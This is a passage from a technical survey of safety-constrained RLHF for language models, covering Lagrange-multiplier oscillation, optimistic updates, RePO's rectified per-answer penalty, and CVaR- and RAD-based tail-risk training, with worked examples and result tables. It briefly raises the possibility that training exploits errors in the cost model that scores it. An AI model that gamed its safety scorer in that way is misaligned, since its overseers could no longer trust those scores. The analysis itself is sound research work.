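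The method it proposes, SAC-ALaM, makes two changes. First, it adds a penalty proportional to the square of the violation. If $F$ is the violation in a state and ρ is the strength of the new penalty, the effective penalty weight while the limit is broken becomes $\lambda + \rho F$. This weight rises as soon as the violation does, much like a proportional term. Second, it calculates a target for each multiplier, the larger of $\lambda + \rho F$ and zero, and trains the network to match them.

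The researchers compared SAC-ALaM with seven other methods on eight simulated robot tasks, using five runs per task. Ordinary multipliers swung strongly, whether they were a single number or the output of a network. PID control reduced the swings but often also reduced the reward. SAC-ALaM had the best overall balance of reward and cost, but it was less stable without the target-matching step.

The paper also proves that the multipliers converge, but the proof assumes that the network can represent them exactly and that the reward and violations curve in a convenient way as functions of the policy. Neural-network policies generally don't meet the second assumption.

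### The average of a run and its final model

A guarantee that covers only the average of a training run, like the one behind ξ-PPO, can hold despite large violations. If the expected cost alternates between +2 and −2, the average is zero, but half of the saved checkpoints exceed a limit of zero. In the table's last row, the average cost is also zero, but the final model gives the full answer either 40% or 10% of the time, depending on whether training stops after an even or odd number of updates.

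Du and colleagues give a guarantee of this kind for language models. Their algorithm returns a policy drawn at random from all training rounds, so the guarantee doesn't apply to the last checkpoint in particular. One part of the bound on the policy's excess cost halves each time the number of rounds quadruples. Other parts depend on the preference data and on how accurately the algorithm estimates costs.

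Li and colleagues use a simple game to show how a final model can fail to converge. One player changes $x$ to raise the product $xy$, while the other changes $y$ to lower it. The solution is $x = y = 0$. If the players move simultaneously with a step size of 0.1, each move takes them about 0.5% further from the solution, and after 1,000 moves they are about 145 times as far away as at the start. Unlike this game, the two-answer example has a KL penalty, and its final policy converges when the step size is small enough. The lack of a guarantee therefore doesn't mean that a particular training run will fail.

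### Optimistic updates

Li and colleagues propose optimistic updates, which use the latest change in the excess to predict the next one. If $e_k$ is the excess at update $k$, the rule for λ is

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(2e_k - e_{k-1})\big).$$

If the excess falls from 2 to 1, λ stays the same, although the ordinary rule would raise it. If the excess falls from 2 to 0.5, λ already falls. The rule is the same as a controller with equal proportional and integral terms. Sohrabi and colleagues had already described this connection for optimistic methods in general.

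The version with a convergence proof also predicts the next policy. At each step, it calculates a provisional policy and λ, then uses them to make the real updates. The proof assumes that some policy stays strictly within the limit, that rewards are bounded, and that the reference model gives every response at least a minimum probability. Under these conditions, the distance from the solution has an upper bound that shrinks by a constant factor at every update. This distance combines the KL divergence between the best policy and the current one with the squared error in λ, so the result applies to the final model.

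A neural network gets only near the solution, and the bound on its remaining distance includes an error term. The multiplier on this term approaches $2/(1-\rho)$, where ρ is now the factor by which the distance bound shrinks. If ρ is 0.99, the multiplier approaches 200. The error term also depends on the minimum response probability, which is extremely small for long responses. Developers therefore can't use the proof to predict how close a real language model will get to its limit.

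Li and colleagues illustrate the method with one prompt and two possible answers. The first answer has a reward of 1 and the second has a reward of 0, but the limit allows the first at most 30% of the time. With β = 0.05 and step sizes of 0.6, the ordinary method kept oscillating, while the optimistic one converged.

The order of the updates also matters. For the policy steps used in the proof, a calculation near the solution shows that the swings grow by about 2% per update if the policy and λ change simultaneously, but shrink by about 1.5% per update if λ changes after the policy and uses the new cost. Reordering the updates may therefore give some of the benefit of optimism.

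### What language-model training runs have measured

Li and colleagues also tested optimistic updates on a reproduction of Alpaca-7B, with the reward and cost models from Beaver-v1. They chose large step sizes to make the ordinary method unstable. The learning rate for the policy was about five times the one used for Beaver-v3, and the step size for λ was more than 12 times as large. With these settings, the optimistic method met its safety limit, while the ordinary method ended training with worse safety scores. The optimistic model also scored better on both helpfulness and safety in evaluations after training.

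This is direct evidence that the multiplier update can affect a language model's final safety. It doesn't show that optimism helps at ordinary step sizes, where the standard method may already be stable. The experiment applied the optimistic correction only to λ, on a logarithmic scale, and trained the policy with ordinary PPO, so the convergence proof doesn't cover the tested version.

Du and colleagues plotted λ over a 20-step training run. λ started at 2, rose while the cost was above the limit and fell once the cost was below it. This matches the first half of the cycle, but the run was too short to show whether the oscillation would repeat or die out.

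Their tests with different limits suggest that such short runs may not have settled.

| Cost limit | Average cost on test prompts | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | −2.47 | −12.34 |
| 1.495 | 3.05 | −9.96 |
| 1.5 | 4.54 | −4.26 |
| 1.6 | 5.63 | 1.66 |

If each run had settled at a binding limit, loosening the limit by 0.2 should have raised the cost by about 0.2, but the measured cost rose by 8.1. Even loosening the limit from 1.495 to 1.5 came with a rise of about 1.5. Training and testing used different cost models, so their scales differ, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The runs may have ended at different points in an oscillation or varied by chance. Repeated runs at each limit could separate these explanations, especially if they lasted long enough for λ to rise and fall several times.

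*RedRFT* (2025), a benchmark for training language models to find prompts that provoke harmful answers, also warns that a badly chosen learning rate for λ causes severe oscillation and unstable training. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only when the average cost is above the limit.

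## Safe averages with unsafe answers: the RePO experiments

Damping the swings in λ steadies the average cost, but a model with a steady average can still give many unsafe answers. Suppose a model's answers to two prompts have costs of −10 and +5. The average is −2.5, which meets a limit of 0 even though the second answer is unsafe. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* uses these numbers to illustrate safety compensation and proposes a training method, RePO, to prevent it.

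When only the average cost is limited, making the safe answers safer allows the unsafe ones to be much worse. If 70% of answers have a cost of −3, the other 30% can average +7 before the overall average reaches zero. If the safe answers have a cost of −10, the other 30% can average about +23.

A single multiplier gives every point of cost the same weight, so training does not necessarily fix the unsafe answers first. At λ = 1, lowering a refusal's cost from −5 to −10 improves the combined score by 5 points, as much as lowering a harmful answer's cost from +5 to 0. The change that loses less reward therefore improves the objective more. The paper's conference abstract describes a matching pattern, in which some responses are overly restrictive while others remain unsafe.

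The researchers give two answers from a Beaver model as an illustration. Asked for good reasons to kill a person, it replied that it couldn't think of any. Asked to explain why a prank video in which someone snatches a police officer's gun would get lots of views, it listed the attractions and mentioned no danger. Two answers can't show that training tolerated the unsafe one because the other was safe, since the unsafe answer might have been just as bad under a different method.

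### The same limit with different prompts

The average cost also depends on the prompts. The RePO researchers scored Alpaca-7B on three sets of prompts, and its average cost was above the limit on the first, near it on the second and below it on the third. A multiplier would have risen on the first set and fallen on the third, even though the model was the same.

The two-answer example shows how this affects training. Suppose some prompts are everyday requests whose answers always have a cost of −3, while the rest allow either the careful or the full answer. With β = 1 and a limit of 0, the best policy is as follows.

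| Share of everyday prompts | λ | Full answers to the risky prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.775 | 25% |
| 20% | 0.563 | 44% |
| 40% | 0.225 | 75% |
| 50% | 0 | 88% |

Once about 46% of the prompts are everyday requests, the limit no longer binds, and the model answers risky prompts as if there were no limit. A developer could cause this just by adding greetings and recipe questions to the training data.

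Dai and colleagues adjusted the mix of prompts at the start of each Safe RLHF round, so the same limit of −3 could have permitted different behaviour in the second and third rounds, even with an unchanged cost scale. The mix also varies between users. Safe answers to harmless prompts lower the model's average cost, but they don't help someone who sends only dangerous requests.

### Further training of a model already under the limit

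In one experiment, the RePO researchers started with a model whose average cost was already within the limit, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. With the limit met, further training on the expected cost favoured helpfulness, and the number of unsafe answers rose. In logs from five runs with different random seeds, the number rose again when the average cost was below the limit.

The two-answer example predicts this behaviour, because a policy below the limit of 0 gains reward by giving the full answer more often. The experiment is some of the more direct evidence that an average limit can make a language model less safe if the model starts below that limit.

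According to the paper's appendix, about a third of the answers in each batch were still unsafe late in Safe RLHF training. If the average cost of such a batch were exactly zero, the unsafe answers would be, on average, twice as far above zero as the safe ones were below it. Under RePO, the number of unsafe answers kept falling until training converged.

### How RePO penalises unsafe answers

RePO goes back to the strict requirement that every answer have a cost of at most zero. The researchers restate it using the part of each cost that lies above zero, $\max(0, c)$. This quantity is never negative, so its average can be zero only if no answer is unsafe. The Lagrangian becomes

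$$L(\pi,\lambda) = \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\max(0,\, c(x,y))].$$

An answer with a cost of −10 now contributes zero, the same as one with a cost of −1, so it can't offset an unsafe answer. The researchers call this step rectification. They prove that the new problem is equivalent to the strict one if λ can grow without bound.

Each training step has four parts:

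1. Sample a batch of prompts, generate answers, and score their reward and cost.
2. Sort the answers into safe ones, with costs of zero or less, and unsafe ones.
3. Train on reward alone for the safe answers, and on reward minus λ times cost, divided by 1 + λ, for the unsafe ones.
4. Raise λ in proportion to the batch average of $\max(0, c)$, up to a fixed ceiling.

The sorting is necessary because the reinforcement learning algorithm uses estimates of how much better or worse an answer is than expected, instead of using costs directly. An answer can be worse than expected and still be safe.

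A batch of four answers with costs of −10, −4, −3 and +5 has an average cost of −3, so under a limit of 0 an ordinary multiplier falls. RePO counts the three negative costs as 0, which makes the average 1.25, and with a step size of 0.1 its λ rises by 0.125. If every answer in the next batch is safe, λ does not change.

Because λ never falls, it can't cycle like an ordinary multiplier, but it also can't come back down after rising too far. If the cost model wrongly scores 2% of harmless answers at +2, λ rises by 0.004 per update until it reaches its ceiling. The researchers added the ceiling because an unlimited penalty could make the model too cautious, and in the Alpaca-7B run they kept λ between 1 and 15. A long run would probably end at 15, so the developer would in effect have chosen the penalty weight by hand, which the multiplier was supposed to make unnecessary.

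With a finite penalty weight, a mildly unsafe answer can still score higher than a safe one. At λ = 15, an answer with a cost of +0.1 incurs a penalty of 1.5, so it outscores the safe alternative if its reward is 2 points higher.

### Results on Alpaca-7B and Llama-3.2-3B

The researchers tested RePO on Alpaca-7B and on Llama-3.2-3B, a smaller and newer model from Meta. They compared it with SACPO, a DPO-based method that trains first for helpfulness and then for safety. The table gives results on PKU-SafeRLHF test prompts, scored by the cost model from Beaver's first round.

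| Starting model | Method | Average cost | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | No further training | 6.24 | 43.99% |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −6.93 | 75.85% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.08% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.46% |

RePO cut the share of unsafe answers by more than half on both models. It also raised Alpaca-7B's average reward by 1.01, while the Safe RLHF model's reward was 0.71 lower than Alpaca-7B's.

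An earlier version of the paper describes the cost column as the change from Alpaca-7B, probably by mistake, since the column lists 6.24 for Alpaca-7B itself. Even if the figures were changes, the average costs would still be far below zero, at −6.26 for Safe RLHF and −7.61 for RePO.

RePO's training also used the cost model that produced these scores, so some of its advantage could come from exploiting that model's errors. As a separate check, the table shows the percentage of answers that GPT-4 rated safe on the PKU-SafeRLHF prompts and on four other test sets.

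| Test set | Alpaca-7B | + Safe RLHF | + RePO | Llama-3.2-3B | + Safe RLHF | + RePO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 48.0 | 81.0 | 94.0 | 37.0 | 73.0 | 86.0 |
| PhysicalSafety | 16.0 | 22.0 | 49.0 | 16.0 | 24.0 | 49.0 |
| CoNa (hateful speech) | 19.8 | 42.7 | 66.7 | 20.2 | 42.6 | 68.0 |
| Controversial | 20.0 | 50.0 | 67.5 | 22.5 | 42.5 | 70.0 |
| MaliciousInstructions | 15.5 | 66.3 | 84.7 | 15.6 | 50.0 | 71.4 |

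RePO beat Safe RLHF in all ten comparisons, so its advantage isn't just an artefact of the cost model. SACPO beat RePO on one test, scoring 80.5% on the Controversial prompts for Alpaca-7B, but that set has only 40 prompts.

Both methods did much worse on unfamiliar prompts. PhysicalSafety contains requests such as explaining why a hiker should taste a colourful mushroom, and about half of the RePO models' answers were still unsafe. RePO's condition applies to every answer in training, but a model that meets it there can still fail on types of request it rarely saw.

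GPT-4 also compared the methods' answers directly. On the PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, the Alpaca-7B model trained with RePO won 63% of its comparisons with Safe RLHF and lost 18%. For Llama-3.2-3B, each method won 42%, even though GPT-4 had rated RePO's answers safe more often. The comparison also covered helpfulness and detail, so RePO's safer answers on that model may have been somewhat lower in quality.

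### Where the Safe RLHF models ended up

The Safe RLHF results for Alpaca-7B come from the released Beaver-v1, which Dai and colleagues had trained with a limit of 0. Apart from rectification, its training also differed from RePO's in using three passes through the data instead of one and a KL coefficient of 0.1 instead of 0.05. For Llama-3.2-3B, the RePO researchers ran Safe RLHF themselves, again with a limit of 0, so the Llama results are the better comparison of the two methods.

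Cost-limited models don't always finish near their limits. Beaver-v1's average cost was 12.5 points below its limit, and the Llama model's was 6.9 points below. Beaver-v1's average can be compared with its limit because it was trained against the same cost model that scored it here.

The Llama result is weak evidence of what an ordinary multiplier would do, because the researchers kept λ between 1 and 80, so the penalty still applied however far the cost fell. In the two-answer example with a cost limit of 0, the best λ is 0.775, and a minimum λ of 1 would hold the expected cost at −0.52.

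Beaver-v1 had no such minimum. If its average cost had stayed 12.5 below the limit, Safe RLHF's rule would have cut λ from 1 to 0.1 in about 70 updates. So a slow multiplier is a full explanation only if the cost fell that far late in training. The average that controlled λ may also have been higher than the one measured here, because training used different prompts and sampled answers with considerable randomness. The team also chose which checkpoint to release.

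Beaver-v1 was probably not the best policy that met the cost limit. A system that passed two-thirds of the test prompts to the original Alpaca-7B and the rest to Beaver-v1 would have an average cost of about zero, so it would also meet the limit. Its average reward would be about 0.47 higher than Beaver-v1's, and its KL penalty would be smaller. This mixture would therefore be a better solution to the problem that Safe RLHF sets, yet about 40% of its answers would be unsafe. (If the published costs are actually changes in cost, the best mixture is half and half, and about a third of its answers would be unsafe.) Beaver-v1's safety therefore owed a great deal to its average cost being below the limit rather than at it.

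We can use the same figures to estimate roughly how strict a useful limit would have to be. Dai and colleagues found that their cost model separates answers into a safe cluster and an unsafe one. If each cluster has the same average cost for every language model, the figures for Alpaca-7B and Beaver-v1 imply averages of about −16 for safe answers and +24 for unsafe ones. These averages predict the other four average costs in the results table to within 0.9 points, which is surprisingly close for such a crude assumption.

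By this estimate, each percentage point of unsafe answers adds about 0.4 to the average cost. A batch with a third of its answers unsafe would average about −3. Keeping the unsafe share below 5% on these prompts would require a limit of about −14, far stricter than 0 or −3. If the costs in the appendix runs were similar, those runs stayed much closer to their limit than Beaver-v1 did and were much less safe.

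### Could RePO push each answer to the boundary?

RePO arguably moves the problem from the average to the individual answer. Once an answer's cost is below zero, RePO trains it on reward alone, so nothing in the objective keeps the cost far below zero. If a slightly riskier version is more helpful, training should raise the cost until the answer is only just safe. An average limit, by contrast, favors very low costs on some answers because they leave room for higher costs on others.

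Costs just below zero would leave a poor safety margin. Under Dai and colleagues' interpretation of the cost, a human annotator has about a 38% chance of labelling an answer unsafe if its cost is −0.5. If every answer had that cost, RePO would apply no penalty and the cost model would rate the policy 100% safe. Errors in the cost model also matter more near zero. If the cost model scores a harmful answer slightly below zero, RePO trains the language model to make that answer more helpful, whereas an ordinary multiplier would still penalise its cost.

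The published results don't support this so far. In the researchers' plots of reward against cost, RePO moves the answers well into the safe region, not just below zero. Unsafe answers can only raise the average cost, so the safe answers from the Alpaca-7B model trained with RePO must have averaged below −14.4, and those from the Llama model below −13.6.

The two clusters are probably the main reason. If a prompt has few possible answers with costs near zero, a model that stops giving a harmful answer will usually switch to a clearly safe one. The RePO run on Alpaca-7B was also short, so optimizing for reward had little time to raise the costs of safe answers again. Both RePO models have slightly higher average costs than the two-cluster estimate, by 0.9 and 0.4 points, which is a faint hint of the predicted effect. But a few especially harmful answers among the remaining unsafe ones would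 also raise the averages. A longer run, or a cost model with more gradations between safe and unsafe, would be a harder test.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF*, which limits average cost, raises a different objection, that enforcing safety on every sample leads to "brittle max-violation optimization". This applies to methods that focus on the single worst answer, but RePO averages violations across a batch, so one extreme score has only a limited effect on each update. A developer worried about thin margins could also count costs above −3, rather than above 0, as violations. Training would then push the cost of each answer towards −3 or below, but it would also penalise many answers that annotators consider safe.

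## Rare severe responses under a satisfied average: the RAD experiments

A limit on the average cost also allows an answer far more harmful than any in the earlier examples, if it is rare enough. Suppose the full answer in the two-answer example costs 99 instead of 3, while the careful answer still costs −1. The expected cost is then $-1 + 100p$, so a limit of 0 allows the full answer once in every 100 responses.

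With an even reference model and β = 1, the multiplier λ that meets this limit is about 0.066, compared with 0.775 in the original example. It is smaller because the full answer's cost is now so high that even this small multiplier lowers its combined score by 6.5. A developer who sees λ settle near zero therefore can't conclude that the remaining unsafe answers are mild.

### How often a severe answer can occur

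If costs have a known floor, a limit on the average does restrict how often severe answers occur. Suppose no answer costs less than $-m$ and the average cost is at most $d$. Adding $m$ to every cost makes them all zero or more and raises the average to at most $d + m$. Answers that cost at least $t$ now contribute at least $t + m$ each, so

$$P(c \ge t) \;\le\; \frac{d + m}{t + m} \qquad \text{for } t > -m.$$

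This is Markov's inequality. With a floor of −1, a limit of 0 and $t$ = 99, the bound is 1/100, which the example reaches exactly. The bound is much weaker when safe answers can score very low. With a floor of −20, a limit of 0 allows up to half of all answers to have a cost of 20 or more, and a limit of −10 still allows up to a quarter. Without a floor, there is no bound.

Negative costs make the problem worse, but it can occur without them. In *Beyond Average Safety*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) prove that even when the measure of harm is never negative, a model can meet the average limit while failures above a threshold occur at any rate, as long as the rate times the threshold is below the limit. With an average limit of 1, for example, nearly 1% of answers could score above 100.

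Experiments with simulated robots show how large the difference can be. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) ran each trained robot for 100 episodes under a cost limit of 25, with costs that could not go below zero. On one navigation task, their own method had an average cost of 20, but its worst ten episodes averaged 204. Across three navigation tasks and five standard methods, the worst tenth of episodes averaged between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit. But only one of the nine combinations of task and method they report met the average limit, so the other eight don't show severe costs under a satisfied average.

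### Measuring the tail

CVaR is the average cost of the worst responses. In the example with a cost of 99, it is 99 for the worst 1%. The worst 5% contain one full answer for every four careful ones, so their average cost is (99 − 4)/5 = 19. The average over all responses is 0.

CVaR is one of the spectral risk measures. Each is a weighted average of the responses' sorted costs, with weights that never fall as the cost rises. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, use several of these measures to train language models. The table applies some of them to the example.

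| Measure | Weight on the worst 1% | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 1% | 0 |
| Linear weighting | 2% | 1.0 |
| Power weighting | 3% | 2.0 |
| Exponential weighting | 3.1% | 2.1 |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 10% | 9 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 20% | 19 |
| CVaR, worst 1% | 100% | 99 |

A related measure, value at risk (VaR), is the cost at a single point in the sorted list. In this example, VaR at the 90% point is −1, so it does not reflect the severe answer.

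A limit on CVaR doesn't rule out severe answers either. If the worst 5% of responses must average 0 or less, the full answer can still appear once in 2,000 responses. If the limit covers only the worst 1%, it can appear once in 10,000.

### Why a learned cost may understate severity

The number 99 is also unrealistic for a learned cost. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two scores is the logarithm of the odds that a person ranks one answer as more harmful than the other. A gap of 100 would mean odds of about 10⁴³ to one, which no set of human rankings could support.

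The gap measures how reliably people agree on which answer is worse, but not how much worse it is. If 99.9% of annotators would judge instructions for making a nerve agent more harmful than a crude insult, the gap between the two is about 6.9. If 99.9% would also judge the insult more harmful than a polite refusal, that gap is about 6.9 too, although the difference in possible damage is far smaller.

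Safety labels record only whether an answer is unsafe, so they don't solve this problem. If the cost model in the example gave the full answer a cost of 9 instead of 99, a limit of 0 would allow it in one response out of ten. CVaR, which averages the costs of the worst responses, uses the same scores and so can't account for the missing severity. A developer who wants costs to reflect damage would have to ask annotators for severity ratings or choose a steeper scale by hand.

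### RAD: comparing whole distributions

Chittepu and colleagues' method, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), compares the trained model's costs with those of the reference model, quantile by quantile, instead of limiting the average cost. The quantile $Q(q)$ is the cost that a share $q$ of responses do not exceed, so $Q(0.5)$ is the median and $Q(0.9)$ marks the start of the worst tenth.

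The ideal is first-order stochastic dominance, which here means that the trained model's cost is no higher than the reference model's at any quantile. Equivalently, the trained model is no more likely than the reference model to exceed any given cost threshold. Stretching or compressing the cost scale doesn't affect this condition as long as the answers keep their order. A learned cost therefore only has to rank answers correctly, including answers to different prompts, even if its scores don't accurately reflect how severe each answer is.

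But dominance is all or nothing, and many pairs of models fail it in both directions. RAD replaces it with a condition on the size of the gaps:

$$G = \int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\big(0,\; Q_{\mathrm{ref}}(q) - Q_\pi(q)\big)\,dq \;\ge\; \kappa.$$

Here κ is the required improvement, and $w(q)$ sets how much each quantile counts. The weights can be equal, or they can be CVaR weights, which count only the worst tenth. This version depends on the cost scale again, because the gaps are in points of cost.

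Training still uses a multiplier, which rises when $G$ is below κ. The researchers sample answers, estimate the quantiles from the answers' costs, and give each answer a bonus for every quantile that its cost doesn't exceed. Low-cost answers get more bonuses, so training makes them more likely.

### The experiments

The team first trained Qwen2.5-3B, a three-billion-parameter model, to follow instructions, then used the result as both the starting model and the reference model. They trained the reward and cost models on BeaverTails, a public dataset with separate human judgements of helpfulness and harmfulness.

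The reference model's average cost was about 0, so the researchers set κ to 10 for RAD and gave Safe RLHF a cost limit of −10. They trained seven versions of RAD with different weights and repeated each run with three random seeds. In the table, "unclear" marks a difference from Safe RLHF that is smaller than its standard deviation across seeds. The fourth column compares each version with Safe RLHF on the risk measure that version was trained to reduce.

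| RAD weighting | Safe answers | Average cost vs Safe RLHF | Own risk measure vs Safe RLHF | HarmBench wins / losses vs Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 92% ± 5 | Unclear | Unclear | 38.0% / 39.8% |
| VaR, 90% point | 88% ± 10 | Higher | Unclear | 39.6% / 31.8% |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 97% ± 0 | Higher | Lower | 28.6% / 24.9% |
| Linear | 94% ± 3 | Unclear | Unclear | 34.2% / 28.9% |
| Wang | 96% ± 0 | Lower | Lower | 24.7% / 25.5% |
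| Power | 96% ± 1 | Unclear | Lower | 30.4% / 20.7% |
| Exponential | 96% ± 1 | Unclear | Lower | 28.0% / 19.9% |

The cost model rated 93% of Safe RLHF's answers safe, compared with 55% for the reference model. The CVaR version cut the unsafe share from Safe RLHF's 7% to 3%, although it lowered average cost from the reference model's level about 92% as much as Safe RLHF did. We should expect this, because the CVaR method ignores the safest 90% of answers, so making a refusal even safer does not improve its objective.

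The tail improved, but the results don't show whether the remaining unsafe answers became less severe, because replacing some unsafe answers with safe ones would also lower the average of the worst tenth. The worst tenth is also a broad tail, so a failure that occurs once in 10,000 responses would make up only a thousandth of it.

RAD's improvement over Safe RLHF probably came from the extra weight on high costs rather than from its different reinforcement learning algorithm. The uniform version used the same algorithm as the other RAD models and did no better than Safe RLHF. However, its three runs varied widely, which makes this conclusion less certain.

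The meaning of "safe" in these figures is somewhat uncertain. Chittepu and colleagues say they trained the cost model with the standard Bradley–Terry objective, but also that they followed Safe RLHF's procedure, which adds safety labels. Without those labels, the cost model's zero point would be arbitrary, and so would the percentages.

HarmBench, a benchmark of requests designed to provoke harmful answers, provides a check that doesn't depend on the cost model. GPT-4o-mini compared pairs of answers and either chose the less harmful one or marked them as tied. All seven RAD versions clearly beat the reference model. Against Safe RLHF, the power version had the clearest advantage, winning 30.4% of comparisons and losing 20.7%. The CVaR version led by less than four points, which is well within the variation between seeds, and the uniform version lost slightly more often than it won.

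The power and exponential weightings, which emphasise high costs without ignoring lower ones, did better on unfamiliar prompts than the version that gave the most safe answers on familiar ones. Their helpfulness scores from the learned reward model were about the same as Safe RLHF's, while the CVaR, VaR and linear versions scored lower.

### What the RAD constraint leaves out

RAD's constraint counts the quantiles where the trained model is safer than the reference model, but not those where it is more harmful. Suppose the reference model's answers all have a cost of 0, while half of the trained model's answers have a cost of −20 and the other half +20. The trained model is safer by 20 in the lower half of the distribution, so with uniform weights $G$ is 10, which meets the constraint of 10 used in the experiments.

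But the average cost is still 0, and the average of the worst tenth has risen from 0 to 20. This model would have failed Safe RLHF's limit of −10. Raising the harmful half's cost from 20 to 100 would increase the average cost to 40, but RAD's constraint would still hold.

CVaR weights have the same weakness within the tail. If the worst 5% of answers have a cost of +20 and all the others have a cost of −20, then half of the worst tenth is 20 better than the reference, and $G$ is again 10. The average cost of the worst tenth hasn't improved, and the worst 5% are more harmful than before.

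Chittepu and colleagues do state the condition that rules this out. Let $B$ be the weighted average of the gaps in the opposite direction, where the trained model is more harmful. They prove that

$$\rho_w(\mathrm{ref}) - \rho_w(\pi) = G - B,$$

where $\rho_w$ is the risk measure with weights $w$. If $B$ is zero, the measure must fall by at least κ. If $B$ is larger than zero, the guaranteed improvement shrinks by that amount, and it disappears once $B$ reaches κ. In the first example, $G$ and $B$ are both 10.

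The researchers write that $B$ typically approaches zero near the end of training, which is plausible because harmful answers receive fewer bonuses than safe ones. However, those bonuses shrink along with the multiplier once $G$ exceeds κ, so the constraint does not force $B$ all the way to zero.

The published comparisons give only the difference $G - B$. Against the reference model, that difference was positive for all seven versions, so each one lowered its own risk measure on the test prompts and was clearly unlike the counterexample. But the constraint alone did not guarantee this result, which depended on how training happened to go. Limiting $G - B$ instead would remove that dependence, since it is the same as limiting the risk measure directly.

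### Other ways to train against the tail

Researchers had fine-tuned language models with CVaR before RAD, but without a cost limit. In *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) used a single reward and trained on the lowest-scoring answers in each batch. One task was to continue a film review in a positive tone. On the most negative openings, the small model GPT-2 had an average sentiment score of −0.44 with their method, compared with −1.16 with ordinary RLHF. The method also reduced toxicity on the hardest prompts in two other tasks.

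Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, trained one model that takes the size of the tail as an input, so that a developer can change it without retraining. They used a formula that, restated for costs and the worst share $s$ of responses, is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_s = \min_{\eta}\; \Big\{\eta + \frac{1}{s}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\, c - \eta)\big]\Big\}.$$

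The best threshold η is the cost at which the tail begins. In the example with a cost of 99, η is −1 for the worst 5%, and the average excess over η across all responses is 1. Dividing that excess by 0.05 and adding η gives −1 + 20 = 19. A small network learns to predict the threshold for each prompt and tail size.

The formula also connects CVaR to RePO, which penalises the part of each cost above a fixed threshold of zero. Setting η to 0 shows that the CVaR can't exceed RePO's average violation divided by $s$. If that average is 0.05, the worst 5% of responses have an average cost of at most 1. RePO therefore gives some control over the tail, but less as the tail gets smaller.

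The two CVaR methods define the tail differently. Chaudhary and colleagues pool the answers to all prompts in a batch, so the worst answers come mostly from difficult prompts. Liu and colleagues take the worst answers to each prompt and then average over prompts, so very safe tails on some prompts can offset harmful tails on others.

A developer can also limit how often failures occur. Entesari and Fazlyab compare the probability that the model gives a known safe reply before and after fine-tuning, and aim to keep the drop within a set threshold for at least 95% of safety examples. They report better results than seven other defences when the fine-tuning data contained harmful examples. Their training uses a smoothed count of failures that gives larger drops more weight, whereas a simple count would not reflect how bad the remaining 5% are.

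*Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies risk measures to the model's drift from the reference model, one token at a time, rather than to harm.

Another approach leaves the model unchanged and filters its answers. *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (2026) adjusts a filter over time to control the CVaR of toxicity. When the filter rejects every candidate, the user gets no answer and the toxicity counts as zero, so the safety figures don't measure how much help users lose.

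### The price of a tail limit

Rare failures are hard to learn from because a batch contains so few of them. In the example with a cost of 99, when the average cost is at the limit of 0, a batch of 64 answers has about a 53% chance of containing no full answers. Its measured average and CVaR are then both −1, so the multiplier falls. One full answer raises the measured average to 0.56. The standard error of the average is about 1.24, compared with 0.22 in the original example.

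Checking a stricter limit takes far more data. To be 95% confident that the full answer appears less than once in 2,000 responses, a developer would need to sample about 6,000 responses without seeing it. *BCPPO* (2026) notes a related problem in reinforcement learning generally, where some cost estimates are based on little data because the events are rare.

CVaR training also wastes most of the data it collects. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues point out in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that a method that learns only from the worst 5% of its samples is 20 times less sample-efficient than ordinary training.

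Standard CVaR training can also miss good strategies, which they call "blindness to success". In their maze, the short route to the target sometimes passes a guard who demands a large payment, while the long route is always safe. In the worst 5% of attempts, the agent either meets the guard or never reaches the target, so it never learns from the long route. If all the worst attempts score the same, there is no training signal.

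Greenberg and colleagues address these difficulties by starting with the whole batch and narrowing it gradually, while sampling dangerous situations more often. Chaudhary and colleagues adopted the gradual narrowing for language models. Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, still describe inefficient sampling and vanishing gradients as limitations of standard CVaR training, and add a second training signal that uses all the data.

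The loss in quality varies by task. When Chaudhary and colleagues narrowed the tail from 40% to 20% of each batch, the average reward rose from 1.57 to 1.76, but perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts ordinary text, also rose, from 46.3 to 48.6. Liu and colleagues compared models trained on the worst 10% and the worst 90% of answers. On film reviews, the model trained on the worst 10% scored much higher on average over the worst 20% of answers (0.66 against 0.29) but lower over the worst 80% (0.79 against 0.89), although the second gap is small relative to the variation between runs. On harmfulness prompts, it did better on both measures. The main tests used a model with only 70 million parameters.

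In some settings, no tested method could make the worst episodes safe without giving up the task. Tetteh and Fleming tried four stronger kinds of constraint on a navigation task with many hazards. As they tightened the constraints, the reward fell to almost nothing, yet the worst tenth of episodes still exceeded the safety limit more than fivefold. But on several walking and running tasks, robots kept their reward and met the limit even in the worst tenth of episodes. The researchers suggest that controlling the worst episodes works when a policy can reliably be both safe and successful in the same episode.

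A language model has an advantage over those robots because it can nearly always refuse. It can therefore probably meet a strict tail limit on most prompts, and is more likely to give unhelpful answers than to break the limit. How much helpfulness to give up depends partly on the size of the tail, and Liu and colleagues found no generally accepted rule for choosing that size, even in fields that have used CVaR for decades.

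## Fixed penalties, barriers and tested margins

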